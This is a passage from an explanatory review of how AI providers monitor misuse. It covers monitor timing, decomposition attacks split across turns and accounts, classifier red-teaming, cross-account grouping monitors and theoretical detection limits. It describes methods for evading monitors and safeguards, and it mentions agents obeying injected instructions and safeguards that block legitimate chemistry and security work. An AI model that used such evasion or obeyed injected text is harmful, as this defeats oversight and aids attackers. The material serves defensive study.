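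The prompt injections are a better reason to judge the AI's actions. The monitor that rated the overall intention of the tasks could hardly distinguish an agent that obeyed the malicious instruction from one that ignored it, because the instruction was in the conversation either way. Given one transcript of each kind, it would score the harmful one higher only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor that read the same text but judged the AI's latest action reached 98.5%. On split tasks, judging the latest action instead of the overall intention lowered recall by only about one percentage point.

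### The harm window

Recall counts a flag as a success even if it comes after the damage. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which runs from the AI's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. The window has a start as well as an end, whereas the IAEA's timeliness goals set only a deadline.

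The transcript with the deceptive emails has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts the email at message 14, but a flag there is too early because drafting harms nobody yet. The window for a timely flag opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. It closes at message 68, when the agent sends the attacker financial data it reached with the stolen passwords, so a flag at message 71 is too late. This window is unusually long, since the median for split tasks is ten messages.

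The first flag of the full-conversation monitor fell inside the window in only 16.6% of harmful cases. The best monitor, which scored selected quotations, managed 49.5%. Even these figures are generous, because the experimenters chose the threshold that gave each monitor its best timing on the test transcripts themselves. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the figures fell to 3.8% and 37.8%:

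| Monitor | First flag in the window | Too early | Too late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Full conversation, overall intention | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Full conversation, latest action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Selected quotations | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, partly because the full-conversation monitor also scores the user's messages. It often flagged a harmful request just before the AI agreed to it, one message before the window opened. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores on the AI's messages, its best result rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

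They also examined 21 early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or searching for a target's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label marking the start of the window was probably placed too late. The remaining one had no harmful content before it. It is unclear whether preparation should count as a violation, as it was for the negotiators of the test-ban treaty, who left it legal.

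An early flag still stops the attack if the provider acts on it, so a provider concerned only with preventing harm would judge the monitors' timing to be much better than it looks from these figures. But an early flag leaves a human reviewer with less evidence. A reviewer who opens the conversation after message 14 finds a draft email that a company's own security staff might write for a training exercise, and has little basis for a decision. Automatic blocking at that point would also stop the security staff, though the false positives should already include such cases if there are enough of them among the harmless controls.

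### Flags after a refusal

Pramod and colleagues used refusals to test whether monitors respond to harm or only to the suspicion of it. They made three copies of each of 548 harmful transcripts. The agent refuses at its first harmful commitment in one copy, at its final one in another, and somewhere between in the third. In the first copy, the agent has not yet done anything harmful when it refuses.

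The monitors flagged many of these copies anyway. The current-message monitor flagged 28%, the quotation monitor 38%, the latest-action monitor 47% and the full-conversation monitor about 95%. All four had thresholds that kept them within the 10% budget on ordinary harmless transcripts. Most of the flags came before the refusal, on preparatory steps.

The full-conversation monitor also gave the refusal an average score of 9.3 out of 10. It was instructed to rate how malicious the tasks were, and an agent that refuses because the tasks look like fraud is in effect labeling them malicious.

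Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent was about to refuse, so there was nothing left to prevent. They also acknowledge that the harmful requests are still in the transcript and are grounds for suspicion. Their count is reasonable for a monitor that interrupts the agent, but less so for a provider deciding whether to investigate the user, because somebody who has failed once may try again. These conversations would get the label for harmful intent but not the one for harmful content.

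### Synthetic transcripts and uncertain labels

Gemma 4 wrote all the agent's messages and the results of its actions, so a monitor may have learned to recognise patterns that real agents do not produce. The basic monitors ranked in much the same order when other models did the judging, but those models were still judging Gemma 4's transcripts.

Language models also marked where most harm windows begin. Pramod and colleagues gave 40 transcripts to a second model, which marked the same starting message in 27 of them. The main rater found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful split-task transcripts, and the team left these out when calculating recall and timing.

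Finally, the transcripts are fixed, so they can't show how an attacker would react. In a small exploratory test, a model reworded the agent's messages after each flag without changing what the agent did. At most two of 40 split tasks escaped detection while remaining harmful. This suggests that the monitors responded to more than wording, but an attacker could also make different requests, which would change the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmark do not measure robustness to an intentional adversary.

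### One correct flag in a thousand

A benchmark needs many harmful conversations, but on a real service they are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor with 95.6% recall and a 10% false-positive rate reads a million conversations:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | About 96 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 99,990 |

About one flag in 1,000 is correct. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, they would need more than 8,000 hours to find the 96 harmful conversations.

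For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, a thousandth of what the benchmark allows. The Oxford monitors could not reach that rate just by raising their thresholds. If a monitor gives 3% of harmless transcripts the top score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least 3%. With the limit set at 2%, five of the six combinations of three basic monitors and two threats had no usable threshold. The benchmark is also too small to demonstrate a rate of 0.01%, because a monitor that raised no false alarms on its 525 harmless test transcripts could still have a true rate of more than 0.5%.

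The rates on real traffic may differ. The harmless transcripts, like the harmful ones, are tasks with several steps, and simple requests would probably cause fewer false alarms. The number of harmful conversations is also an assumption. If a provider could select a group of users in which one conversation in 100 was harmful, about one in eleven of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

A 10% false-positive rate is more tolerable if a flag only triggers a second, more careful check. Suppose the second check correctly flags 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It would flag about 91 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, so nearly half its flags would be correct. This may be optimistic, since the harmless conversations it receives resemble harmful ones enough for the first monitor to have flagged them.

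### Answers judged in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a two-stage system of this kind. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model writing the answer. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. The system flagged 0.05% of requests when Anthropic tried it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

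Even this low rate would produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests were as rare as in the example. Out of a million requests, the system would flag 500, and at most 100 of them could be harmful. The comparison is rough because the 0.05% rate is for requests, not whole conversations.

Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Testers could get past both if the harmful meaning was apparent only from reading the two together. The researchers therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the output in context.

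Testers were paid to look for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 on the one with the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two systems had been equally strong and the discoveries independent, there would still have been about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer in the second system.

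Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final two-stage system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours of testing, and no method worked on all eight questions. This is strong evidence about how well the system resists attempts to obtain a prohibited answer, including gradual ones, but much weaker evidence about decomposition, because the testers were not trying to assemble a prohibited result from permitted answers.

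An average flag rate can also hide a burden concentrated on some users. The predecessor of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested in 2025, refused an additional 0.38% of requests on real traffic. It blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of those the model had already refused. Chemists' work is close to the information the safeguard protects.

### TurnGate

A monitor meant to catch a hazardous task split into steps has to check whether an answer would complete the task, even if the answer looks harmless. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor, called TurnGate. It reads the conversation, the user's latest request and the model's proposed answer, then either lets the answer through or blocks it before the user sees it.

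The aim is to block at the first turn where the user would have enough information to carry out the harmful goal:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

Here $g$ is the harmful goal and $x_t$ is everything in the conversation up to turn $t$, including the proposed answer. $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if a capable person could achieve $g$ with that information, and 0 otherwise. When $\mathrm{Suff}$ becomes 1 depends on the answers as well as the questions. If Ben asks for candles and the shop has run out, he still can't hold the party, but a monitor that reads only his questions couldn't detect that.

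TurnGate has no access to $g$ when it is in use, so it has to learn to recognize completion. Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker produced the harmful ones by trying different sequences of questions until a judge decided it had enough information. The harmless ones used similar technical language for legitimate purposes. Training rewarded TurnGate for letting early answers through and for blocking the completing one. It penalized TurnGate for missing that answer, for blocking too soon and for blocking a harmless conversation.

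The tests used goals that had not appeared in training:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations let through | Blocked at the exact turn | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the answers too | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

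Even with access to the answers, GPT-5.2 missed most attacks. TurnGate, a much smaller model with special training, stopped more than four-fifths of them while letting through about as many harmless conversations. Much of its advantage came from blocking sooner. The last stage of training cut missed attacks from 37.9% to 17.7%, but early blocks rose more (from 27.8% to 40.9%) than exact ones (from 34.3% to 41.4%).

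TurnGate also blocked one in six harmless conversations. The harmless conversations were deliberately similar to attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. But TurnGate ends the conversation when it blocks, which would again mainly affect chemists and security specialists. Training on one subject also carried over only partly to the other. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity.

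TurnGate let 26% of attacks succeed in the first round of five attempts when the attacker could respond to a block by trying another route. After five rounds, just under 68% had succeeded. If each round had carried an independent 26% chance of success, the figure would have been about 78%, so some goals evidently remained hard to reach. A provider could limit the number of rounds by suspending an account after a few blocks, though the attacker might then open another.

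The timing of the check matters too. *THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that also evaluates the model's answers, but only after the user has received them, and uses the result at the next turn. The paper argues that a single partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation. This is true of most answers in a decomposition attack, but once an answer supplies the last missing piece, the attacker can stop before the monitor uses its evaluation of that answer.

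A simpler approach is to review only the accumulated requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Salami Slicing Threat* that this blocked at least 44.8% of the attacks they designed.

### Conversation-level safeguards at OpenAI

Companies have begun to describe similar safeguards for their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations about self-harm and violence, where the user's intent can typically be recognized only from the conversation as a whole. The model that answers the user has to detect the pattern itself, and GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models in all of these tests. OpenAI also tested it with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

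The card also describes tests with automated attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes a test with a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resisted 95% of independent attempts would pass a ten-attempt test only about 60% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors, and OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the model in normal use.

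According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its monitoring systems consider more context for users it assesses as high-risk, and the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from them. A flag is more likely to be correct in a group where attackers are more common, but this approach depends partly on the earlier decision about who is high-risk.

These documents give less information about errors than the academic tests do. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. The increase could reflect higher recall, more false positives or both. The company acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users. It also warns that extra checks for GPT-6 Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some tasks with no obvious connection to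 cybersecurity.

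## Can a provider find one task spread over many accounts?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign mentioned earlier, in which hackers used Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into the computers of roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The hackers wrote a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The program kept track of the attack and combined the results.

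The hackers also told Claude, falsely, that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, so the case does not show how far they would have got with innocent-looking jobs alone.

Anthropic's only explanation of how it found them is that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. Investigators then spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as they identified them. Anthropic therefore seems to have connected the evidence from separate sessions mostly after it detected the attack, and a more patient group might have escaped detection.

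Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### What links accounts in practice

OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another with a temporary email address. OpenAI found the accounts through its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", which it does not explain. Some of the requests, such as one about antivirus settings, may have looked suspicious by themselves, so finding them is only weak evidence that OpenAI could find a task made entirely of ordinary requests.

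Accounts can also share traces unrelated to what their users ask. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which someone reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address they had used to register a ChatGPT account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies used to collect Claude's answers as training material for their own models. Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests helped investigators work out who was behind the accounts. The prompts also helped, because tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of accounts look suspicious even if a single one might seem harmless.

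Copying a model is easier to detect in this way than a split task, because copying takes an enormous number of similar requests, while a split task may need only a few.

Shared traces can also mislead, because one account can contain the work of several unrelated people. Anthropic found that Alibaba reached Claude through two large pools of fraudulent accounts, and that some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several organisations used the same resellers. In another case, a hacker used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and mixed the attack with the customers' own traffic. The same would happen in the village shop if Ben charged his candles to a neighbour's tab. Anthropic now tries to trace fraudulent reseller accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

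An attacker may also use several companies' models in one operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. Companies can sometimes connect such activity by publishing what they find. A report by Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link an influence operation to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

### Keeping a record for each account

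Companies rarely publish error rates for these investigations, so most measurements come from academic tests. In the simplest case, a person spreads a task over many conversations on one account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of test questions for this case, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

The questions had to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, and models with strong safety training had to refuse them. Strong models willing to answer also had to agree on the answer, which served as a check that the question had one. Only 50 biology questions survived from 4,800 candidates, along with some on cybersecurity. The strict selection lets the benchmark measure what an attacker gains from a guarded model:

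$$\text{uplift} = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the guarded model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model gets right alone. The weak model would get an easy question right anyway, so the guarded model would add nothing.

When the experimenters asked GPT-5 the biology questions directly, it answered 1.3% correctly, because it refused almost all of them. When a weak model split the questions into smaller ones, asked GPT-5 those and combined the answers, it got 50.6% right. The weak model alone did little better than guessing.

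Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A guard model that read one prompt at a time reached 0.60 on the split questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

They then simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts each. Showing a monitor only the latest prompts works badly, because the attacker can push harmful ones out of view by asking many harmless questions. Their monitor instead keeps up to 30 prompts that looked most suspicious when first scored, however old they are, and judges them together. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained guard model as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. Attackers could still drive up false positives by adding more harmless questions.

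This design scores each prompt alone to decide what to record, so it may never record a completely ordinary step, and a larger judge cannot fix that. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a different kind of record. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the AI's answers and marks which components the user has obtained. The marks accumulate, and the system flags the user once they cover a set share of the components of any listed attack. In effect, the bookkeeper has a checklist of what a party requires and ticks off flour when Ben buys it, whether or not the purchase is suspicious.

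The test used 336 cases, and the published percentages correspond to the following counts:

| What the detector uses | Attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 of 168 (44.6%) | 3 of 168 (1.8%) |
| The 20 messages most similar to known attack components | 121 of 168 (72.0%) | 7 of 168 (4.2%) |
| The checklist | 126 of 168 (75.0%) | 6 of 168 (3.6%) |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all, since the checklist caught only five more attacks than the selected messages did. The checklist had a clearer advantage when the attacker flooded the record with 25 copies of one session, with recall of 66% compared with 43% for the selected messages.

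There were only two kinds of attack, and a checklist cannot detect an attack that nobody has listed. The marks also never expire. Page's test for missing plutonium subtracts an allowance for ordinary error after every balance, but the checklist makes no such allowance for everyday activity, so a villager who has shopped for ten years will have bought everything a party needs.

Both designs depend on the attacker keeping one account. Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts takes money and effort and may itself look odd, but this evidently did not deter the malware developer in OpenAI's report. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could make changing accounts harder by checking identities or payments more strictly.

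### Grouping similar requests from strangers

A provider that doesn't know which accounts belong together can look for requests that do. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that does this while the requests are arriving:

1. An ordinary monitor reads each request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
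2. A second model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing group. The request joins the most similar group, or starts a new one if none is similar enough.
4. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates, whichever accounts they came from.
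5. If the group has gathered enough suspicion, or the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, a language model reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse it.

A group has gathered enough suspicion when its $k$ highest scores add up to more than a limit $h$:

$$s_{(1)} + s_{(2)} + \dots + s_{(k)} > h$$

Each of the $k$ entries must also exceed a minimum score. Suppose $k$ is 4, $h$ is 2, and the ordinary monitor refuses requests that score 0.8 or more. Four accounts send related requests that score 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5. The ordinary monitor lets all four through, but their scores add up to 2.15, which is above $h$, so the language model reviews them.

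Only the highest scores in a group count, so a thousand requests that score 0.01 hardly matter. But a large group is still more likely than a small one to contain four fairly high scores by chance.

The groups also make the system fast enough for live traffic. If 30,000 earlier conversations form 1,000 groups, the system compares a new request with 1,000 groups instead of 30,000 conversations. Only the last step is slow, and few requests reach it. Brown and colleagues report a negligible added delay for about 99% of traffic.

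Grouping by similarity suits some split tasks better than others, because it relies on the pieces of an attack sharing subtle features that come from their common goal. This is plausible for hacking, where several jobs may concern the same program or file. Ben's flour and candles have nothing in common except the party, so a clerk who sorted orders by similarity would put his candles with everyone else's candles. A checklist could connect the candles with the flour, but only once somebody had worked out which accounts to combine. A single checklist for the whole village would show only that each item had been bought by somebody.

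### Results on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weaker model supervises several copies of GPT-5.2. The supervisor is told to solve a hacking exercise and gives each copy a narrow job that looks like ordinary engineering. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone and 37–40% with the copies' help.

In a first comparison, a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught almost every attack split within a single conversation, but only 20% of those distributed in this way. It did much better in the main test, where an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

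The main test hid 50 distributed attacks among harmless programming and web tasks. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to make their judgements.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

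Grouping therefore caught about 11 more attacks per hundred at the same false-positive rate when harmless traffic was heavier. At a looser setting, it caught 85% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor at the same catch rate. Brown and colleagues add that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very heavy. The table does not show this clearly because the false-positive rates at the two traffic levels differ.

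The paper also reports that grouping catches attacks about 30% earlier. At the looser setting, the attacker took 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 under a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. The notation suggests that these step counts are 99th percentiles, close to the worst case, rather than averages. A missed attack counts at its full length, and even the grouping monitor missed 15% of attacks, so the difference may partly reflect how long the missed attacks were.

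A false-positive rate of 1.47% is still high for a safeguard that refuses requests. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, the monitor would interrupt about 147 harmless conversations for every harmful one in the traffic. The weak signals from each attack would also be spread across a hundred times more harmless traffic than in the hardest test.

The rate could be much higher for security professionals. The test policy treats every hacking exercise as prohibited, though Brown and colleagues do not argue that providers should, and most of the harmless traffic is ordinary programming or web use. A monitor could therefore do well partly by detecting that a request is about hacking. A harder test would include honest users who ask for the same capabilities as the attacker, since their requests would tend to be grouped with the attacker's.

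### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, whose scores and groupings they could see. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the testers split a task inside one conversation. With so few sessions, the true rate could still be as low as about 90%. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the testers planted text to deceive the model that reviews the groups. Brown and colleagues designed the monitor to catch tasks split across accounts, but they give no such count for those attacks.

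The testers found two main weaknesses. Pieces of the same attack could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms. The final version consults several related groups at once, removes duplicate evidence and ranks the rest by how suspicious it is. A determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

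The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which its designers had not expected. People attempting jailbreaks tend to reuse variants of the same attempt, even after changing accounts, so the groups contained many near-copies. The monitor flagged more of the harmful requests as related activity built up in other sessions, while more text within the same conversation helped only at first.

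### The privacy cost of reading across users

A monitor that groups related requests across accounts has to process every conversation. It stores extracts from the suspicious ones and shows them to a model that is judging a different user. If 1% of requests reached that stage on a service with 100 million requests a day, the model would read a million of them daily, many alongside other users' conversations. The IAEA also combines many kinds of information when it evaluates a whole state, but that state's government has accepted inspection.

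People may object less to a model reading their conversations than to a person doing so, but people do review some cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators review concerning activity to understand what the user was doing and how. Such a review can expose private information about people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic found that some Chinese AI companies had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude, apparently without telling the customers. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Those companies were responsible for the exposure, but Anthropic learned what the data contained while investigating the accounts.

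Brown and colleagues measure recall, false positives and delay, but not how much private text their monitor stores or reveals. Some features of existing designs would limit the intrusion. The simplest is to escalate rarely, so that most conversations get only an automatic score and are never compared in full with anyone else's. A checklist like the one in *Magnet* could also store only yes-or-no marks for each user and discard the text. But a mark recording that somebody has obtained part of a weapon is sensitive too, and without the text, a user who disputes it could not show that the model misclassified a chemistry lesson.

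Providers could also keep records only briefly. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an AI agent to its owner by searching for planted markers in the sessions that were active when the agent encountered them. The search covers a narrow period and uses a short-lived cache. This design is meant to save computation, but it would also reduce how much private text is stored. It suits a search for something that has just happened, but not a protracted attack. A provider that deleted its records after a week would no longer have the record of Ben's flour if he came back for the candles later than that.

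A provider could also show analysts patterns instead of individual conversations. Brown and colleagues mention Clio, a system that groups millions of conversation extracts to reveal coordinated abuse, and that its developers presented in 2024 as privacy-preserving. They note that the developers published no quantitative evaluation of how well it finds such abuse. Statistical offices often protect individuals by withholding figures for very small groups. The same rule would help hide 24,000 honest customers from an analyst, but it would also hide a task spread over five accounts.

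## What can be detected when the accounts cannot be linked?

Suppose Ben stops using a tab and asks five people from other villages to buy one item each, in cash. He collects everything in his kitchen. The bookkeeper has five sales to strangers and no record that connects them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, by Bowen Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, works out how well any monitor could do in this position. The monitor's intelligence matters less than how many honest people want the same things and whether the shopkeeper would recognise those people.

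### Linkable groups and access coalitions

Sun and colleagues group the same requests in two ways. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example through a shared account. An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers reach the same party, whether one person or several working together. Ben's five buyers form five linkable groups but one access coalition. The village football club, whose members all buy on a single tab, is one linkable group containing many access coalitions.

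Both mismatches occur with AI services. The malware developer who opened a new ChatGPT account for every conversation was one coalition spread over many groups. The opposite happens when people buy access from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market that serves users in regions where the leading companies restrict access. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found resellers passing customers' prompts through fraudulently opened accounts. One reseller had nearly 900 active users.

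Harm depends on the coalitions, but the provider sees only the groups. To find out what can be detected in principle, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender that lacks only knowledge of the coalitions. It has unlimited computing power, remembers every request, and knows which requests are linkable and which piece of which harmful task each answer would supply. No real monitor with the same traffic can beat it, because the ideal defender could ignore its extra knowledge and copy the real monitor's decisions.

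### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces, and three accounts that cannot be linked each ask for one. The accounts could all belong to an attacker who combines the answers, or they could belong to three people who will never meet. The wording, timing and order of the requests are the same in both cases.

The defender sees the same first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. (If it decides partly at random, this holds when the random draws are the same in both.) The second request then follows the same history, so the second decision is also the same, and so is the third. If the defender allows all three requests, the attacker completes the task in one world and nobody completes it in the other. If it blocks one, it either prevents an attack or only inconveniences a stranger, and it never learns which.

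Analysing the traffic more cleverly doesn't help. A provider would get the same results in both worlds whether it summarised the requests, drafted the answers before releasing them or studied the model's internal activity. Sun and colleagues prove this for anything the provider computes from the requests alone. Checking a draft answer may still be worthwhile because the provider can remove dangerous details, but the draft contains no information about who will combine it with what.

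The argument shows that both worlds are possible, not that they are equally likely. Five strangers who buy flour, sugar, cups, candles and a banner within ten minutes are more likely to be working for Ben than five who buy the same things over a month. A provider can act on such odds. The ideal defender may use every such clue, so how well it does depends on how much the clues reveal.

### The price of stopping one attempt

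Sun and colleagues first calculate the hardest case, in which the clues carry no information. For each step the attacker needs, some number of harmless users request the same capability; these are called matched benign requests. Given everything the defender can see, all the requests for that step are equally likely to be the attacker's. The attacker gets one attempt at each step.

As with a message filter, blocking then stops attackers and honest users at the same rate. If ten honest villagers and one of Ben's helpers each order candles, the shopkeeper must turn away five honest customers on average to have a 50% chance of stopping the helper. The shopkeeper can again turn away fewer honest customers by withholding only the necessary item that the fewest honest people want.

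The same reasoning applied to many tasks gives the lowest attack success rate (ASR) that a defender can guarantee for every task:

$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

$B$ is the number of harmless requests the defender blocks on average. $D$ is the number it would have to block to withhold, for every task, the necessary step that the fewest harmless users want. A defender willing to block $D/2$ harmless requests on average can reduce attack success to 50%.

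It can do this with a single random draw that, with probability $B/D$, blocks the least disruptive step of every task for everyone, and otherwise blocks nothing. Separate draws for each task would cause the same disruption on average but protect less if even one completed task would be a disaster. With two tasks and a 50% chance of stopping each, separate draws let at least one through 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a shared draw.

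Sun and colleagues' dataset has 91 harmful tasks made up of 365 steps. If each step has one matched benign request, $D$ is 91, and complete protection means blocking 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.9%. If a provider is willing to block only 1% of them, or 3.65 on average, the attacker succeeds 96% of the time.

Stopping every task affects a large share of harmless requests because the tasks are short. They average four steps, so withholding one step per task affects about a quarter of those requests. For a task with twenty equally popular steps, it would affect only a twentieth. The share is also smaller when steps differ in popularity, because the defender can withhold the least popular one. In the full set of 11,393 matched requests, some steps have 10 requests and others as many as 53, and stopping every task affects 17.5% of harmless requests. Stopping only a quarter of the tasks,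 chosen for their unpopular steps, affects 2.2%. The share falls further if tasks have steps in common, because withholding one step can then stop several tasks.

### When honest users are regulars

The defender does much better if honest users come back and the provider recognises them. If the churchwarden and the café owner buy nearly all the candles in the village, for example, the shopkeeper can refuse candles to first-time buyers. Each regular is refused once, but Ben's helpers never get any candles.

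In the most favourable arrangement Sun and colleagues consider, all the harmless requests for a given step come from one stable group. The defender picks one necessary step in each of the 91 tasks and blocks the first request for it from any new group. This stops every one-attempt attack while refusing about 91 of the 11,393 harmless requests, or 0.8%. If every honest user instead arrives through a new, unrecognisable account, the same protection means refusing 17.5% of harmless requests. The requests are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the provider can recognise the people who send them.

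Real services presumably lie between these extremes. Sun and colleagues simulated 800 ways of assigning harmless requests to groups and let the defender block 1% of those requests under the rule about newcomers. The attack success rate had a median of 80.2% and ranged from 36% at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th.

Services that hide users' identities push a provider towards the more burdensome options. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) describe numerous start-ups that sell "unlinkable inference", forwarding a customer's prompts to the AI company after removing identifying data such as the internet address. These customers may have good reasons for wanting privacy, but the AI company cannot tell any of them from a new user.

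### What retries change

A real attacker can try again after a refusal. If both attackers and honest users may make up to $R$ attempts at each step, the formula becomes

$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,\bigl(R - (R-1)\beta\bigr)}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of harmless matched requests that the provider blocks, including repeated ones. The symbol $d$ is the share of harmless users' original requests that ask for the cheapest step of some task. It plays the role of $D$, expressed as a share of demand. In the example with one matched request per step, $d$ is 91/365, or 0.249. When $R$ is 1, the formula reduces to the earlier result, $1 - \beta/d$.

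When $d = 0.0506$ and the provider blocks 1% of harmless requests, an attacker with one attempt succeeds $1 - 0.01/0.0506$, or 80.2%, of the time. With sixteen attempts, the expression in the large brackets is 15.85, and attack success rises to 98.75%. These figures match the medians for the 800 simulated groupings. Even in the arrangement most favourable to the provider, attack success at the same 1% limit rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

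Part of this increase comes from how the formula counts refusals. To stop an attacker who tries sixteen times, the provider has to refuse all sixteen requests. An honest user who wants the same thing also tries sixteen times and uses up sixteen refusals, so the 1% limit now covers far fewer people. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts each honest user once, and only if every attempt fails:

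$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{f}{d}\right)$$

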